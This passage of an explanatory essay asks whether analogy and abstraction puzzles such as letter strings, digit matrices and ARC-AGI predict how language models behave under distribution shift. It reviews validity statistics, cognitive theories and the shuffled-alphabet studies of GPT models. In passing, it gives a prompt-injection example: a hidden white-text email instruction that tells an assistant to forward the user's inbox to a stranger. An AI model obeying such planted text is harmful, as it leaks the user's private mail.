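# Do abstraction and analogy tests predict how models behave under distribution shift?

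## What do these tests ask, and what would it mean for them to predict behaviour?

Abstraction and analogy tests are short puzzles that require little knowledge but a fair amount of reasoning. In an abstraction test, the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. In an analogy test, the solver applies a relation from one set of items to another. Psychologists have long given such puzzles to people, and AI researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. Announcements of new models now routinely include scores on one family of these puzzles, the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

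Abstraction and analogy tests are appealing because models in use keep encountering inputs their developers did not foresee, and a puzzle nobody has seen before seems like a small, controlled example of that. Whether a model's score predicts its behaviour outside the puzzles is a separate question, and the answer depends on what "new" means and what counts as a prediction.

### Three small puzzles

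If the string *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change in the same way? Most people say *ijl*, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet as in the example. Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, gives two rival answers: *ijd*, which follows from the rule "put a d at the end", and *abd*, which follows from the rule "write abd whatever comes in". The example fits both rules. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that these problems have no single correct answer, although people tend to agree on one.

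The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string problems in the 1980s as a miniature world for studying analogy. They get harder when the new string differs from the old one in more than its letters. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives three examples in which the solver must change a new string in the same way that *abc* changes to *abd*. In *ppqqrrss* the natural unit is a pair of letters, *srqp* runs backwards, and the last letter of *xyz* has no successor. For *xyz*, a solver may wrap round to the start of the alphabet and write *xya*, or mirror the change by moving the first letter back one and write *wyz*.

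The second format comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test in which shapes fill a three-by-three grid and the solver supplies the missing one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a version in digits so that a model without vision could attempt it:

```
2 3 4
3 4 5
4 5 ?
```

Digits rise by one along each row, so the answer is 6. Other problems repeat the same three digits in a different order in each row. For example, in the rows 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, the blank is 5. In logic problems, one cell combines the contents of two others. Harder problems have several digits in each cell, with a separate rule for each position. Using digits removes the visual part of Raven's test, in which the solver must first see where one shape ends and the next begins.

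ARC-AGI puzzles use coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019 alongside a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and then a test grid for the solver to transform. Grids run from a single cell to 30 by 30, in ten colours, and language models usually receive them as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Here is a tiny puzzle in that style, close to one that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, reproduce:

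```
1 4 6  ->  4
2 5 9  ->  5
7 3 8  ->  ?
```

On a screen, this is a row of three coloured squares that turns into one square. The rule is "keep the middle colour", and the answer is 3. Most puzzles are larger. In another example from Beger and colleagues, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects from a grid containing several.

The test has three generations. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. ARC-AGI-3 drops the worked examples. The solver enters something like a simple video game, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The solver's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

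### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from, in training or later tuning, and the data it is used on. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines a shift in terms of probabilities: the training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y, and the later data follow a different one. Because p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), the change can be in the distribution of inputs, in the correct output for a given input, or in both. Out-of-distribution generalization means performing correctly despite such a change.

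In a surface shift, the symbols, format, size or wording change but the rule stays the same. For example, a customer-service assistant tuned on tidy messages might receive the same refund request in slang, with half the words misspelt, and the right reply would still be the same. Statisticians call the general case covariate shift, in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not.

In a task shift, the rule or the task itself is new to the model. For example, a new tax law may change the answer to "how much can I deduct?", or a user may want help with a software tool released after the model's training ended. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term concept shift when the link between input and right answer changes. For tasks outside the training data, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) refers to generalization "at the level of tasks instead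 of samples".

An adversarial shift is one that somebody makes on purpose so that the model fails or misbehaves. For example, if an assistant reads a user's email, someone could send the user a message with an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

Real cases do not always fit a single category. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies how requests to a deployed model differ between months, groups of users and regions, and these differences mix new wording with new tasks. An attacker may use only odd spelling. It is also hard to find an input that is certainly unfamiliar to a model trained on a large part of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories free of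 typing errors, so that any typo in a later input is new to it. Nobody can do that with a commercial model, so claims that a task is "novel" for one usually rest on inference.

ARC-AGI's designers intend each puzzle to be a small task shift, with a rule the solver has never met. But a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that if the hidden test puzzles resemble the public ones, this training can cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model needs little adaptation to solve the test.

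### Shortcuts

Several rules can fit the same few examples. A shortcut is an unintended rule that gives right answers on the examples seen but can fail on others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A rule based on shape fits these pictures perfectly, but so does one based on position, or one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures of the same kind, but they can be told apart using pictures with the stars moved or the sizes scrambled.

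The same is true of the letter strings. The table below applies four rules, all of which turn *abc* into *abd*, to three problems. The last column uses a made-up alphabet in which *l* and *t* have swapped places, so *t* comes straight after *k*.

| Rule | *ijk* | *pqrs* | *ijk*, with *l* and *t* swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet given (intended) | *ijl* | *pqrt* | *ijt* |
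| Replace the third letter with the next one in the alphabet given | *ijl* | *pqss* | *ijt* |
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the ordinary alphabet | *ijl* | *pqrt* | *ijl* |
| Replace the last letter with *d* | *ijd* | *pqrd* | *ijd* |

The top three rules all turn *ijk* into *ijl*, so a marker who sees only that answer cannot tell which rule produced it. A longer string separates the rule about the third letter from the other two. Reciting the ordinary alphabet still works on a longer string, and can be detected only by changing the alphabet itself. How much a correct answer reveals therefore depends on which other rules the item excludes.

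Grid puzzles have the same weakness. The digits in the example above are only labels for colours, but a solver that reads them as numbers can still find a pattern. "Return the second-smallest number" gives 4 and 5 for the two demonstrations, just as "keep the middle colour" does, but on the test row it gives 7, which is wrong.

Which rule counts as "intended" is a human judgement. Webb and colleagues, for example, relied on their own intuition to decide which letter-string answers to mark correct. A shortcut describes the examples as well as the intended rule does, but it gives answers people did not want in cases the examples did not cover.

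### What a forecast needs

A test has construct validity when it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts later performance, as one part of construct validity. Here, the outcome must be something the test did not itself measure. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if students who do well on it go on to get better degrees, whatever one thinks of the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that this matters in practice because users want a system that can do mathematics and don't care about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark.

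Even if a test predicts how people behave, its predictions have to be checked again on models. Psychologists regard Raven's matrices as one of the best measures of how well a person reasons about unfamiliar problems, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that what a score could mean depends on who or what takes the test.

The usual check is a correlation across models. Researchers rank a set of models by puzzle score and again by the outcome of interest, then measure how closely the two rankings match. Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the puzzles and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the outcome, the squared gaps add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120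 = 0.8. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) computes ρ across 53 models for every pair of 56 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a stricter test. It hides one benchmark, predicts its scores from the others, and measures the error on models that weren't used to fit the prediction.

Both methods have too few models to compare. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, cite advice to use at least ten, and note that with fifteen the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Two unrelated abilities would then show a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty. With thirty models, the standard error is still about 0.19. Even a very high correlation can be uncertain. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the effects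 of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes and found a correlation of 0.92, with a 95% interval that reached down to 0.50.

These calculations also wrongly assume that the models are independent. Companies release families of models that share data and design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same provider, or of the same architecture or similar size, make more similar mistakes. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the errors of 17 models that read images and text overlapped so much that, when voting on a question, they were equivalent to fewer than three independent models. That figure applies to voting and does not convert directly into a sample size for a correlation, but it suggests that thirty models on a leaderboard can provide much less evidence than thirty independent ones. Some leaderboards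 also list one model several times. In Zhu's data, each row is a model at a particular setting for how long it reasons. Desai and colleagues account for the relationships between models by resampling whole families when they calculate margins of error, which makes the margins wider.

A different problem arises when scores crowd near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 puzzles, chance alone moves the score of a model that would get 97% right in the long run by about 1.7 points either way, so a model that scores 96 and another that scores 98 may well be equally good. If every model in the sample scores between 95 and 99, their order is largely luck and can predict little about their behaviour under distribution shift. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, examines five benchmarks question by question and finds each least informative about the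 models at the top of its range. Scores bunched near zero cause the same problem.

Finally, a correlation can be real and have little to do with abstraction. Newer and larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so the correlation may reflect a general capability factor, a single number per model extracted statistically from many benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also find that scores on benchmarks with the same answer format sometimes correlate more strongly than scores on benchmarks that test the same ability.

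### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a puzzle score "generalizes" may mean one of two things. The stability claim is that the score holds up when the test changes. For example, a model that solves letter strings in the ordinary alphabet also solves them in a scrambled one, or a model can fill the blank in a digit matrix wherever the blank is. The forecasting claim is that the score predicts behaviour on something else, such as accuracy on misspelt customer messages, success with an unfamiliar tool, or resistance to a hidden instruction in an email. One model and two versions of a puzzle are enough to test the stability claim, but testing the forecasting claim requires many models and an outcome from outside the test.

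If a model's puzzle score is unstable, it is also less useful for forecasting, in part because the instability casts doubt on what the score measures. People expect a puzzle score to carry over because they take it to reflect skill at finding rules. If the model succeeds only with the familiar alphabet, its success depends partly on familiarity, and there is less reason to expect success where familiarity is missing. Lewis and Mitchell draw this inference when they write that a lack of robustness means benchmark scores might predict real-world performance poorly.

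The other reason is that measurement noise lowers correlations. Dementaviciute and colleagues use an old correction for this noise, which can be rearranged to show the size of the effect. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is how well it agrees with itself when repeated. For example, the puzzle rankings might shift so much between versions that their reliability as a gauge of rule-finding skill is only 0.5. If that skill truly correlates at 0.8 with an outcome whose reliability is 0.9, the observed correlation is about 0.54.

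Neither reason is decisive. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on the original puzzles and 60, 50 and 40 on altered ones. All three fail the stability test badly, but their ranking is unchanged, and a rank correlation uses only the ranking. The original score could still predict which model copes best elsewhere. A score that depends heavily on familiar material may also predict success on any outcome that depends on the same familiarity, as plenty of everyday work does.

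Conversely, a model might solve letter strings in any alphabet, using the intended rule every time, and still follow an instruction in the white text to forward the inbox. Stability would then hold in full, but the forecast would fail, because continuing a pattern and recognising whose instructions to follow may be different skills.

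## Why expect a test of analogy to say anything about new situations?

People often assume that continuing a string of letters and recognising whose instructions to follow depend on the same general ability. Whether that is reasonable depends on how a solver uses familiar cases to handle a new one. Psychologists have rival theories of how this happens, most of which began as theories of concepts, and these theories give different reasons for trusting or ignoring a puzzle score.

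### Concepts and new cases

On the oldest view, a concept is a definition, a list of features that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. "Triangle" works this way. Someone who knows the definition will recognise a triangle in any colour or size, so passing a test of that knowledge would predict success under every change in surface features.

Few everyday concepts have a set of defining features, as "triangle" does. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to list the attributes of ordinary things from six categories, such as furniture and fruit, with twenty members in each. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. The attribute shared by all the fruits was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Each member of a category shared some attributes with some of the others.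 People judged the members with the most widely shared attributes to be the most typical. For instance, they rated a chair as more typical of furniture than a telephone.

Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* explains that such categories are useful because attributes come in bundles (wings go with feathers more often than with fur), so placing a thing in a category yields a lot of information for little effort. If people judge a new case by its closeness to a prototype (a summary of the typical member), transfer should fade gradually as cases become less typical. A score on typical puzzles would then predict performance on typical cases better than on odd ones. Other psychologists, though not Rosch, proposed prototypes as a model of how people process categories. Their evidence was that after learning to sort patterns into groups, people classify the central pattern of a group, which they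 have never seen, almost as fast and accurately as the patterns they trained on.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, showed that a memory for individual examples could produce the same result without any summary. In their model, a new item calls up similar stored items, and the solver gives it the category of whatever comes back. Each item in one of their examples has four features, coded 1 or 0. The solver has seen 1110 and 1010 in category A, and 0001 and 1100 in category B, and now meets 1101. Let each mismatched feature multiply similarity by s, a number between 0 and 1. If all four features count equally, the new item's similarity to the two A items is s² and s³, and to the two B items it is s² and s. The probability of answering B is the B total divided by the total for all four:

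(s + s²) / (s + 2s² + s³) = 1 / (1 + s)

With s = 0.2, that is 83%. Most of it comes from one stored item, 1100, which differs from the new one in one feature. Because similarities multiply, one near-copy in memory counts for more than two moderately similar items. In 1986, Robert Nosofsky extended the model to features that vary continuously. In his version, similarity decreases with distance, and attention gives more weight to the dimensions that matter.

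If a solver relies on stored examples, its test score predicts success only where it has similar examples to draw on. A high score on letter strings would help predict how it handles other letter strings, but would be of little use for predicting how it handles tax law. Some researchers think language models generalize in roughly this way.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin objected in 1985 that similarity explains too little, because any two things are similar in countless respects. They argued that people's theories of how the world works determine which respects count. For example, a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed strikes onlookers as drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, although hardly anyone has "jumps into pools" stored as a feature of drunkenness. On this view, a solver who understands the causes involved can transfer that knowledge to cases that look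 like nothing seen before. This view gives the least support to using abstract puzzles as forecasts, because their designers remove the knowledge a solver would need in an unfamiliar situation at work.

Core knowledge, the last of these theories, concerns where concepts start. Spelke (2000) argues from studies of infants that people begin life with separate systems for objects, persons, places and numbers. These systems handle abstract facts, such as that an object continues to exist when something hides it, but each covers only its own domain. An infant's grasp of hidden objects should therefore carry over to new objects but not to numbers. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, count four systems and perhaps a fifth. According to Carey and Spelke, in *Science and Core Knowledge*, the systems resemble scientific theories only in some ways, and Susan Carey's later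 work describes how children build concepts, such as fractions, that no core system contains. The designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles drew on this theory and restricted the puzzles to core knowledge, such as objects and basic geometry, so that solvers need no schooling. But if the core systems are separate, a high score may reflect skill with shapes and objects more than a skill that extends to contracts or emails.

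### Two accounts of analogy

Theories of analogy offer a better reason to expect test performance to carry over to new situations, because they describe a process that might work the same way on any material. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) proposed the most influential theory, which divides knowledge into objects, attributes of single objects ("the sun is yellow") and relations between objects ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as "causes" does in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve".

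In the comparison of an atom to the solar system, the solver pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, and drops attributes such as the sun's yellow color. Some relations carry over, so the electron revolves around the nucleus. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because it belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it, whereas a change in temperature would not affect which body revolves around the other. Gentner calls the preference for connected systems systematicity. More than forty years later, Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reports general agreement that analogical mapping works by aligning relations in this way.

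The same steps apply to a letter string from the first section: if *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *xyz* change?

1. Each letter in *abc* follows the one before it in the alphabet, and the same is true of *xyz*, so the solver pairs *a* with *x*, *b* with *y* and *c* with *z*.
2. The solver drops the attribute of being the letter *c*.
3. The relation between old and new string carries over: replace the last letter with its successor.
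4. In an alphabet that does not wrap round, *z* has no successor.

The mapping is sound but gives no answer. The mirror answer, *wyz*, requires *successor* in one string to correspond to *predecessor* in the other, but the 1983 theory allows only identical relations to correspond. To reach it, someone would first have to describe the strings differently.

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell built the program Copycat to handle this kind of problem. It has a network of concepts, such as *first*, *last*, *successor* and *predecessor*, in which related concepts lie close together. Small routines compete, partly at random, to find bonds between letters and correspondences between strings. A number called the temperature measures how incoherent the current interpretation is. The higher the temperature, the more random the program's choices.

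On *xyz*, Copycat usually begins as structure mapping does, by pairing *c* with *z*, and gets stuck at the same point. The temperature then rises, and the program breaks some of the structures it has built. It may now pair *z* with *a* instead, because they are the last and first letters of the alphabet. *First* then slips to its opposite, *last*, which makes related concepts more likely to slip too: *rightmost* becomes *leftmost*, and *successor* becomes *predecessor*. The rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", which gives *wyz*. Copycat finds this answer in a minority of runs and more often gives *xyd*, which copies the *d* literally.

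The two camps disagreed about which part of analogy-making is hard. David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter complained in 1992 that structure-mapping programs received descriptions in which a person had already picked out the relevant relations. Gentner's group replied in 1998 that mapping should be a general process, and that Copycat worked only in a tiny domain its programmers had built by hand.

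Both complaints affect what a test score could predict. Gentner's mapping rules depend on the form of the knowledge, not its content, so a solver that applies them well to letters should also apply them well to atoms, as long as it represents the right relations in both. But if analogy is mostly a matter of finding the right description, success depends on knowing the domain. Copycat is an extreme example, since it gives flexible, human-looking answers to letter-string problems but can do nothing else.

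### Chollet's route from puzzles to novelty

François Chollet's argument for the ARC-AGI puzzles does not depend on any of these theories of concepts being right. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, he starts from the complaint that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Two programs might play a game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Slightly simplified, each task in the range of interest contributes

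skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and intelligence is the average over tasks. Priors are the part of the solution already in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty compares two programs, the shortest one that handles the training examples and the shortest one that handles the test. It is the share of the second program that the first does not already supply. If the rule that fits the examples also solves the test, the difficulty is near zero. With everything else equal, a system that needs four times as much priors and experience counts as a quarter as intelligent.

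The argument depends on how the puzzles are designed. Each puzzle is unlike the others, so a solver cannot succeed from memory, and each gives too few examples for statistical fitting. The puzzles require only core knowledge, so all solvers start roughly equal. A solver that succeeds must therefore have worked out a new rule from a few examples, and one that can do this repeatedly should be able to do it outside the puzzles as well.

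That last step is an empirical claim that the definition does not establish. Applying the definition also requires more information than a leaderboard provides. A puzzle score measures the skill a model reached, but the definition divides skill by priors and experience, and outsiders know neither for a commercial model. Chollet's quantities also depend on the length of the shortest program for a task, which no program can compute in general, so they guide the design of a test but the test does not measure them.

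ARC Prize Foundation staff have a practical check for novelty in ARC-AGI-3's game-like environments. They ask whether one program could solve two environments while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the two environments are probably too alike. The check only compares environments with each other, so a model may still have trained on something close to both.

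### Do people carry solutions across?

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a problem about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

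Before working on this, some of the students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not a small one, so he divides his army and sends a small group down each road so that they all arrive together. Armies correspond to rays and roads to paths through the body. In structure-mapping terms, the relations match well, but the two problems share hardly any attributes.

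| What people had before the ray problem | People | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Fortress story to reread, and advice that it might help | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, one about the fortress, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The same three stories, with a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| Fortress story alone, memorised, before any hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same 37 people, after a hint | 37 | 76% |

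The hint was only that one of the stories might be relevant, not which one or how to use it. The groups with and without the hint recalled about the same amount of the fortress story, so poor memory cannot explain the hint's effect. Of the 15 people without a hint, 12 said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. Two of the three who succeeded gave only part of the solution and had not considered the stories either, so perhaps one person in fifteen noticed the analogy. Some of these groups are very small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone et al. (2001) report that typically about 10% of people solve the problem with no story and 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it once they receive the hint.

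People also did better when the story matched the problem more closely. In another version, the general divides his army to stage an impressive parade, so the troops still converge but there is no enemy or attack. Among people advised to use the story, 49% solved the ray problem after reading the parade version, compared with 76% after reading the fortress version.

Seeing more than one example can help people notice an analogy on their own, but not reliably. Needham and Begg (1991) describe a 1983 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people who had read two similar stories transferred the idea without a hint. A later experiment found no such transfer when a new experimenter handed out the ray problem, printed in a different ink and typeface. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) got more transfer with several stories, but only when people had made specific comparisons between them. The stories'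 shared idea was the same in all these cases, so a surface change in the setting was enough to stop people using something they knew.

A letter-string problem comes with an example and an instruction to use it, as in the hint condition. It can therefore measure how well somebody maps one case onto another without testing whether they would notice the relevant case unprompted, which most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to do. This limits its value as a forecast, because in ordinary life nobody says which past case is relevant. The results also fit badly with the ARC Prize Foundation's claim that human reasoning, unlike that of models, is not bound by domain knowledge. Participants could reason well enough to solve the problem, but most did not apply what they had learned about a general in a memory exercise until someone told them to look for it.

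### What Raven-type scores predict in people

Gick and Holyoak compared groups, so their experiments cannot show whether people who are better at puzzles also cope better in other situations. Psychologists study that by comparing individuals. Most large reviews combine Raven's matrices with other tests of general cognitive ability, although Raven's is not interchangeable with them. In a 2015 analysis of three large samples, Gilles Gignac estimated that about half the variation in Raven scores reflects general ability and about a quarter is specific to Raven's kind of problem.

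The link with intelligence is stronger for school results. In a 2015 review covering more than 105,000 pupils, Bettina Roth and colleagues estimated the correlation between intelligence and grades at 0.54 after statistical corrections. For nonverbal tests such as Raven's, the correlation was about 0.44.

For work, the standard estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was long 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who also gave 0.56 for success in job training. They had corrected both figures upward, because an employer who hires only high scorers never learns how low scorers would have done, and this narrow range of scores makes the correlation among employees look too small. Paul Sackett and colleagues showed in 2022 that reviewers had applied this correction far too widely. Many of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers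 had often chosen on other grounds, so the range of scores was not nearly as narrow as reviewers had assumed. Sackett's team revised the job performance figure to 0.31, and in a 2024 review of studies from this century they found 0.22. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in job performance that the test accounts for, which falls from 26% to about 10% and then to about 5%.

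Even the best-studied human tests of this kind predict job performance only modestly. They do so across a wide range of jobs, which gives some support to the idea of a general ability. But most of the studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings of ordinary work, and few isolate how people handle situations they have never met.

Practice on one task, however, often does little to improve performance on others. In a 1980 experiment, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon had a student practise repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he learned to encode them as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he managed about six. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a memory task raised scores on Raven-type tests, but later trials that gave the comparison group an equally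 demanding activity mostly failed to find the effect. In 2019, Giovanni Sala and colleagues combined the results of earlier reviews of such training. They estimated the transfer to distant tasks at about zero after accounting for the type of comparison group and the tendency to publish positive results.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Untrained people differ in ways that affect their performance on many tasks, and a Raven score reflects some of those differences. Practising one task improves performance on that task and closely similar ones, but not on others. So a score best predicts performance on other tasks when the person has not trained for the test.

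### From people to machines

The main objection to applying this evidence to AI is that the correlations in people depend on their having limited memories and broadly similar upbringings, and on their seldom spending years practising matrix puzzles. These conditions make it hard for a person to score well without reasoning well, but a machine can get the same score by other means. The winner of the first public ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and there is no reason to expect that program to handle a misspelt refund request. Current models may also have had the equivalent of the digit student's 230 hours of practice many times over. When the ARC Prize Foundation was checking Google's Gemini 3, it found the model using the puzzles' own code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although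 the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The Foundation takes this as a sign that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model.

Defenders of the tests can reply that a score can predict how a model behaves under distribution shift even if the two don't share a mechanism. A lender may find that people who pay their phone bills on time also repay loans, and can use that fact without knowing why. If models with higher puzzle scores also do better under distribution shift, the score has predictive validity for models, however they reach their answers. Test designers can also make rehearsal less useful by using hidden puzzles that differ in kind from anything public, as the Foundation now recommends.

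The reply is sound, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use the human evidence as a reason to trust a model's score. Researchers also have to keep checking whether models' scores predict their behavior in new situations, because that link can change whenever a developer starts training on the puzzles. In the same way, a lender's rule would stop working if applicants learned that paying the phone bill was enough to get a loan.

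## Do models still solve analogies when the symbols and formats are changed?

Changing a puzzle's symbols or format while keeping its rule shows how much a model's score depends on familiar material. These experiments test only the stability claim, that a score holds up when the test itself changes. The best-known ones come from a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the argument about why these two failed still matters because it comes up again whenever a newer model fails an altered test.

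### GPT-3 and the shuffled alphabet

Webb and colleagues began the dispute with a study that compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 received no practice problems. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds on letter strings and 1.88 times on digit matrices. If the students had got half the letter strings right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. GPT-3 and the students also did worst on much the same kinds of letter string. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training.

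Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, doubted that the problems were new to GPT-3. When they asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, it produced some, which suggests that its training text contained them. They also had another explanation for the shared pattern of difficulty: people struggle with hard problems and so write fewer solutions to them, which leaves a model less to learn from. To make the problems less familiar, they put the alphabet in a random order. Here are two stretches of it:

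```
... k w b f z t ...
... q a h v g m ...
```

Every problem began by showing the solver the whole shuffled alphabet. Hodel and West also doubled the step size, so that a letter might move two places along instead of one. Here is one of their problems:

```
q a h v  ->  q a h m
k w b f  ->  ?
```

1. The first three letters of *qahv* stay the same, and *v* becomes *m*.
2. The new alphabet runs *v g m*, so *m* is two places after *v*.
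3. The last letter of the new string is *f*, and the alphabet runs *f z t* from there.
4. Two places after *f* is *t*, so the answer is *kwbt*.

Wrong answers can show how a solver interpreted the rule. A solver who writes *kwbz* has understood that the last letter moves along the new alphabet but has got the distance wrong, while one who writes *kwbm* has copied the *m* literally.

At the University of Washington, 121 students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. The first author of the GPT-3 study had expected people to find them much harder too. GPT-3's accuracy depended on the kind of change:

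| Change | Example in the ordinary alphabet | GPT-3, shuffled alphabet and double steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | *abcd* → *abcde* | below 10% |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | *abcd* → *abce* | below 10% |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | *bcde* → *acde* | below 10% |
| Repair a letter that is out of sequence | *abcwe* → *abcde* | below 10% |
| Delete a doubled letter | *abbcde* → *abcde* | roughly as before |
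| Sort the letters | *adcbe* → *abcde* | roughly as before |

Deleting and sorting use only letters already in the string, while the other four changes need a letter from elsewhere in the alphabet. GPT-3's difficulty therefore seems to start when it has to retrieve a letter from an unfamiliar sequence.

### Was the problem counting?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reported similar failures in GPT models in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, arguing that a shuffled alphabet adds a step that has little to do with analogy. To see that *m* comes two places after *v*, a solver has to find positions in a list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. Psychologists call a step that a test requires but does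 not aim to measure an auxiliary demand. For example, a child who cannot read will fail a written arithmetic test even if they are good at arithmetic.

To test this idea, Webb and colleagues gave an early-2024 version of GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code. They did not tell it to use the tool or mention that positions mattered. On the problem above, GPT-4 wrote a short program that numbered the letters from 0. It found *v* at 15 and *m* at 17, added the difference, 2, to *f*'s position, 6, and returned the letter at 8, *t*. With the tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people, and without it GPT-4 did significantly worse. GPT-4 with the tool did equally well on a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up, so memory of Hodel and West's published problems cannot explain the result.

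With the tool, GPT-4 did as well as people but solved only 70 of 120 problems. On problems with single steps, it solved 37 of the 40 that involved adding, replacing or deleting a letter. Across both step sizes, it failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence and 14 of the 20 that required sorting. Most of those wrong answers followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "swap the second and fourth letters" instead of "sort". Such answers made up 46% of all GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

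The best evidence for the counting explanation comes from ten problems in which GPT-4 had to extend a string with a double step. It got nine wrong, each time assuming a step of one instead of using code to measure it. It did measure the step in the problem it got right.

The main comparison has a weakness, though. GPT-4 could write out its reasoning at length in the condition with code, but the prompt in the condition without code told it to give only the answer. The improvement may come as much from written reasoning as from counting, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

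### Lewis and Mitchell's larger study

Later in 2024, Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver does not need to know the letters' positions, because anyone looking at the shuffled alphabet can see that *z* follows *f* without knowing that *f* is the seventh letter. They added that turning letters into numbers defeats the purpose of the test, because Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems.

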